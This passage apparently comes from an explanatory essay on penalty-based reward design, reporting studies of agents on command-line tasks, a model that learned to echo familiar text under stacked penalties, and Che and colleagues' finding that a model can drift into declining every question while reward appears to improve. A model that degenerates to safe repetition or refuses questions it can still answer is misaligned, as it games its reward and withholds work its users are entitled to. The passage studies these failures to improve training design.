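A penalty combined with a reward for success did not make agents passive on command-line tasks. They took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 without the penalty, and committed 0.66 violations instead of 3.71. But they solved only about a tenth of the tasks either way, so the test can't show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent. The penalties were also specified by hand from each domain's rules.

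Several modest penalties can also add up to an excessive one. *RLNVR* (2025) penalised a language model separately for repetition, lack of variety and other faults. The combined penalties outweighed the reward, and the model learned to echo familiar text because that was the safest output. The developers cut the penalties by 60–75%. They recommend keeping the total below half of the typical reward, but their reduced maximum of 0.85 still exceeded the typical reward of 0.1 to 0.8.

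Even a sensible weight can fail because of the way a model learns. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An ideal agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.82 for $\lambda = 4.5$. They prove that a model can instead drift towards declining every question if answering them all loses reward on average and the model uses a shared internal signal to decide when to answer. In their tests, within ten training updates, a small language model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards 0 during this drift, so it looks to the designer like steady improvement.

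Training can also change the penalty's effective weight. A common method compares several responses to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. Once answers are so rare that each group contains at most one, a wrong answer has the same effect on training whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. Che and colleagues calculate that the model then learns as if $\lambda$ were 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.5. They instead train the model to always answer and state its confidence, and apply the threshold only after training. This works for questions because someone can withhold a doubtful answer, but a robot can't undo an action such as breaking a vase.
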